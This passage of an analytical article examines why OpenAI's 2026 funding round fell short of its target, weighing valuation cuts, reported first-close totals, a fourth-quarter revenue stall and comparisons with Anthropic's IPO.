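The $11 billion first close was also large for these buyers. Most of the March money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Bloomberg reported at the time that venture investors were putting in about $10 billion. Many of the same firms returned in the autumn. The first close exceeded that $10 billion, the $8.3 billion raised in August 2025 and the entire October 2024 round. The comparison with March is inexact because the $11 billion includes SoftBank's unknown share and the $10 billion does not. Still, investment funds may have bought nearly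 as much as they usually did. In the autumn, OpenAI lacked another partner on the scale of Amazon or Nvidia.

OpenAI could also accept less money because it still had the funds it raised in March. Investors started the talks, according to the Financial Times, and *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* (Wheatley, 2026) identifies them as investors from the UAE. A company in this position can put its valuation ahead of the amount it raises. If OpenAI had lowered its valuation to $1.1 trillion, it would have given up 1.8% of its shares for $20 billion instead of 1.6%. It could have made that concession before November 6 and evidently preferred not to.

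OpenAI's forecasts gave it some reason to hold out. It has told investors that it expects revenue to grow from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, according to Faisal. If that forecast was right, buyers were paying about 12 times 2027 revenue, and selling them shares more cheaply in November would look like a mistake.

### Investors who bought less at the lower price

In an ordinary negotiation, the buyer asks for a discount and then buys. OpenAI's investors got the discount by October 22, but by the deadline eight days later, some had reduced the sums they meant to invest and others had stayed out entirely. Haggling over price can explain why OpenAI gave the discount, but it doesn't fully explain why some investors cut back after getting it.

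The September offer makes this harder to explain. OpenAI's final price was only 4% above the $1.2 trillion that investors had proposed, and its sales had grown quickly in the meantime. If those investors had been ready to buy $30 billion of shares at $1.2 trillion, a 4% increase should not have cut demand by almost two-thirds. Something else must have lowered their estimate of the company's value or of the price at which they could resell their shares.

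That argument depends on how much the investors offered to put in at $1.2 trillion, which nobody has reported. They may have wanted to invest only about $10 billion, in which case they got roughly the deal they had proposed, and the $30 billion target was OpenAI's own from the beginning. The shortfall would then reflect a badly chosen target more than a loss of confidence. But that wouldn't explain the reductions at the deadline, since those investors had been planning to buy more.

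Friar's own account is hard to reconcile with the view that this was ordinary bargaining. According to Ehsan, Friar said in the television interview that the higher valuation started with a media report and never came from OpenAI. It is unclear whether Friar meant $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion. The denial is easier to accept for $1.5 trillion, because the Financial Times reported from documents that OpenAI had pitched $1.4 trillion in October. If Friar was denying both, OpenAI never offered a discount, and investors took little more than a third of the planned round at the first price they were given.

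The claim that investors came to OpenAI also fits September better than November. One person told Bloomberg for its September 29 story that investors were driving demand for the round, and a source close to the company would have had good reason to say so. Within six weeks OpenAI was setting deadlines and asking banks to find individual buyers. It would have had little need to do either if investors had wanted more shares than it was selling.

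## Which explanation fits the evidence

On November 6, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the round EconoTimes was covering was still open. OpenAI spent the next four weeks looking for up to $9 billion more. Events in those weeks help distinguish between the explanations, because by the end of November Anthropic's share sale was over and AI stocks had partly recovered.

### Whether OpenAI had $11 billion or $15 billion

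CNBC reported on November 12 that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation, according to a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The prediction market Kalshi posted the same figure four minutes later without a source. The attribution to CNBC means the figure deserves more weight than Kalshi's post alone would give it, but neither post says who supplied the money or whether OpenAI had received it.

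On December 1 the Financial Times reported that the round was still unfilled and that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. According to Faisal, the newspaper cited six people familiar with the fundraising and put the money secured at about $11 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) gives the same figure, but it probably comes from the same report, so it adds little evidence.

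A round's total does not normally fall unless investors withdraw, and nobody has reported a withdrawal. Both figures can be right if they cover different things. Faisal describes the $11 billion as secured "in a first close", so the Financial Times may have been repeating the size of the November 6 payment. CNBC may have added about $4 billion that investors had promised or paid since. Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz could have supplied that money, since all three planned to invest and no newsroom had placed them in the first close. However, no report connects them to the extra $4 billion, and CNBC or the person who relayed its figure may have been wrong.

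On December 1, OpenAI was short of its reduced target by $5 billion (25%) on the higher figure, or $9 billion (45%) on the lower one. Its IPO filing should show which figure is right, because US rules require a company to list the unregistered shares it sold in the previous three years, with dates and amounts.

### The revenue shortfall in the fourth quarter

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, the Wall Street Journal reported on December 3. 박 (2026) notes in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of the article, that only one of the Journal's sources said revenue was about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast for the quarter, the figure that drew the most attention. Neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much as the company expected. The sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2,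 OpenAI's latest model.

The 20% gap is credible because it matches OpenAI's statement to the press in October that it still expected to reach $70 billion. If revenue had grown at a constant monthly rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December, it would have reached $62.6 billion at the end of November. November's actual $50 billion was 20% below that. The match also suggests that the $70 billion target was on the net basis, which counts only OpenAI's own share of partner sales. To reach it, OpenAI would have had to increase its revenue by 40% in December.

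OpenAI's forecast for the whole year, by contrast, left no room for growth in the fourth quarter, as investors could have calculated. OpenAI told them to expect $35 billion of revenue in 2026. Sales for the first nine months were about $22.4 billion, and a fourth quarter at a flat annual rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. Steady growth to a $70 billion rate would have brought the total to about $38 billion. But to meet the 2027 forecast of $105 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month of that year, starting from a $50 billion annual rate in December 2026.

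Annualized revenue is partly an estimate. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to explain its method to *Fortune*. Revenue could therefore be growing somewhat or declining slightly even when the reported figure is flat, but a 20% shortfall is too large to be explained by rounding.

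Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that slower growth "could be one reason" OpenAI had trouble filling the round. The dates limit how much slower growth can explain. Investors had to commit by October 30, when sales had been flat for a month at most, and no report says that OpenAI had shown them October's figures. The Journal's article also came out two days after the Financial Times reported that the round was stuck.

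The stall is a better explanation for late November. On November 10 OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter results, with sales up nearly 50%, but by then the growth had stopped. When the company replied to the Financial Times in December, it again cited third-quarter growth, this time a 70% rise in annualized revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). Any investor who asked about October and November would have received a less encouraging answer. If that investor had accepted a $1.25 trillion valuation because they expected revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, the same multiple of $50 billion would value OpenAI at about $890 billion, barely more than it was worth in March.

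### Was money scarce for everyone, or only for OpenAI?

Investors had plenty of money for Anthropic's IPO in November, although they paid a quarter less per share than early forecasts suggested. AI companies in general were under pressure. According to Landymore, one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble".

Later share prices are stronger evidence that the problem was specific to OpenAI. On Friday, December 4, after the Journal's revenue report, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat and 45% above their IPO price, according to Forlini. If investors had been giving up on AI developers, they would have sold Anthropic as well. Forlini attributes part of the day's losses to a Senate hearing on Nvidia, which complicates the comparison, but the rise in Anthropic's shares since November 18 does not depend on that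 day's trading.

OpenAI's spending plans also set it apart from most companies seeking money. 박 reports that its computing commitments through the end of the decade had reached about $750 billion, compared with the $665 billion reported in July. Kitson adds that OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes cheap loans hard to get. Many private companies lack a rating, but few need to raise billions of dollars so often.

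Money was therefore tight for AI companies generally at the end of October, when OpenAI's deadline fell, and much less so by December. The October sell-off can explain part of the original shortfall, but it cannot easily explain why the round was still unfilled a month later. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is that OpenAI's shares, unlike Anthropic's, were hard to resell, so investors may have had money for AI but not for private AI shares of any kind.

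American mutual funds have to publish their holdings regularly, which would help decide between the explanations. Bloomberg reported that the fund manager T. Rowe Price took part in the first close. If its funds bought a lot of Anthropic and little of OpenAI in the same quarter, they were choosing between the companies. If they bought little of either, they were probably short of money or wary of the whole industry. Funds that turned OpenAI down don't have to explain why, but their holdings would still show whether they bought Anthropic instead.

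### Would a lower price have filled the round?

October's 11% discount had not been enough, and according to Kitson, some backers already on board were irritated that OpenAI presented the lower valuation as a benefit. Their complaint also counts against Friar's statement that the higher valuation had come from the media and never from OpenAI, since the company could hardly present a reduction as a benefit if it had never asked for more.

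One adviser told the Financial Times that not a single wealthy client wanted to take part. This suggests that the price was far too high for these clients, or that they disliked something else about the offer. Wealthy people disagree about what a company is worth, so if $1.25 trillion had been only slightly too high, we might expect at least a few to have bought. The refusals are sometimes cited as proof that price did not matter, but a price that was far too high would also explain them. However, nobody has reported how many clients the adviser had. Faisal and Landymore describe one adviser, while Kitson writes of "certain advisers", which may make the evidence look broader than it is.

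Price also seems to have mattered a good deal. The News International reported that valuation was the main concern about OpenAI in December, ahead of its ability to raise cash. Some investors also thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion. Suppose an investor expected a listing at $1.2 trillion and wanted a 20% return for the risk and the wait. That investor would have accepted a valuation of no more than $1 trillion in November, and so would have refused both of OpenAI's prices.

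The largest backers may have been less sensitive to price because they were getting more than shares. CNBC had linked the Emirati talks on computing capacity to the round only by their timing, but Dina, citing the Financial Times, reports that Emirati investors would probably put in the most money and that "as part of the deal" OpenAI would get an option to lease new capacity in the region. A family office in Chicago gets only the stock, so the $1.25 trillion valuation was effectively a higher price for the investors OpenAI was asking to supply the rest.

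OpenAI could almost certainly have found buyers by cutting the price enough, since few investors would have refused its stock at half the price. The evidence doesn't show how large a cut it needed, but OpenAI could have afforded to try one. If it had sold the remaining $9 billion at a $1.1 trillion valuation and compensated the investors who had already paid, it would have owed them about $1.3 billion of extra stock, a little over 0.1% of the company. The larger drawback would have been a lower reference price for the IPO.

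Anthropic's rising share price is now a test of the argument that OpenAI was expensive only compared with Anthropic. At 45% above its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion, and OpenAI's asking price was more than 40% lower. If buyers still stay away at that discount, they have some other objection.

The final size and price of the round will be the clearest evidence of which explanation is right. If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, it needed more time, not a lower price. If it cuts the price and then raises the money, the price was the obstacle. If the round stayed unfilled even after a large cut, the obstacle would probably be the accounts, or investors' fear that they could not resell the shares at a profit.

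### Did the revenue correction cause the price cut?

OpenAI cut the price two weeks after the Financial Times reported that the company's annualized revenue was about $20 billion lower than investors had thought. A connection is plausible, but it depends on when investors learned of the lower figure. Landymore writes that OpenAI told them in September, a month after giving them the higher one. If so, they may have known before they heard the $1.4 trillion price, and the lower figure would not have been new to them when OpenAI cut that price.

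Other accounts fit poorly with that version. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the lower figure was for the end of September, and reports of $70 billion had appeared only late that month. *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (The Irish Times, 2026) confirms that the $70 billion was also for September. Landymore probably confused the month the revenue covered with the month investors heard about it. OpenAI could have given some investors an estimate before September ended, as it did with the $70 billion, but no other account reports this.

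| Date in 2026 | Price | Revenue figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 15–16 | Investors offer $1.2 trillion; OpenAI wants at least $1.5 trillion | |
| Late September | | Press reports give about $70 billion |
| September 29 | Bloomberg reports an asking price of $1.4 trillion | |
| October 8 | | Financial Times and Reuters report almost $50 billion |
| October 22 | CNBC reports a cut to $1.25 trillion | |

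Judging by these dates, most investors probably heard the $1.4 trillion price when they expected revenue of $70 billion, then learned that revenue was lower, and then got a discount. A falling market is a weaker explanation for the discount, because AI stocks had been rising for several days before October 22 and had their heaviest losses of the month afterwards.

The offer in mid-September complicates the argument. Investors had proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion, as Dina reported, before either revenue figure appeared in the press. If they had based that offer on revenue of $70 billion, the correction should have lowered it to about $860 billion at the same multiple. Investors instead bought in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. They may not have been the same investors, but those who bought in evidently did not value OpenAI simply by multiplying its revenue.

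The correction more likely weakened OpenAI's case for a price well above investors' first offer. It removed a growth figure that had made $1.4 trillion look reasonable, which left the price close to that first offer. The correction contributed to the cut, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the cause, and no investor quoted in the published accounts gave it as the reason.

If OpenAI's IPO filing separates partner sales from the rest, it would show how much of the $20 billion came from counting those sales differently. To learn what investors heard in September, someone would have to publish OpenAI's dated presentations to them. The Financial Times has seen documents from both the revenue disclosure and the October pitch but has not published them.

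### Was the round short of buyers, or only slow?

OpenAI had reason not to hurry, because it did not need the money by Christmas. It said it held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, and a person familiar with its finances gave *Fortune* the same figure. The company expected to use up $45 billion in 2026, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites. At that rate, which may well rise, the cash would last almost three years without the new round, and the missing $9 billion would add less than two and a half months.

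Some of the delay was also planned. According to Dina, the Financial Times reported on October 30, the day of the deadline, that wealthy individuals would be able to buy later at the same price through a retail offering. Banks need time to prepare such an offering and approach their clients.

Patience is a less convincing explanation for why OpenAI had to extend the deadline. The large funds had already decided to buy less than OpenAI wanted, and the reported totals do not suggest that they changed their minds. If the $15 billion figure is right, OpenAI raised $4 billion in the six days after the first close and nothing in the next 19, as far as anyone has reported. If the $11 billion figure is right, it raised nothing in all 25 days. Anthropic completed the largest IPO in history over the same period.

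So the round was short of large buyers. It may also have been short of individual buyers, but that is less certain because the press has not reported when the retail offering opened, or whether it had opened by December 1. The adviser's clients' lack of interest is a bad sign, but OpenAI would need only a small fraction of the world's wealthy investors to invest.

The result of the final close would settle most of this question. If OpenAI reaches $20 billion at the same price, mainly from individuals and funds that had not invested before, the money was slow to arrive. If the round stops at $11 billion or $15 billion, or existing shareholders supply the rest, OpenAI could not find enough new buyers. OpenAI does not have to announce either result, but it must publish its registration statement before it can sell shares to the public, which it plans to do in the first half of 2027.
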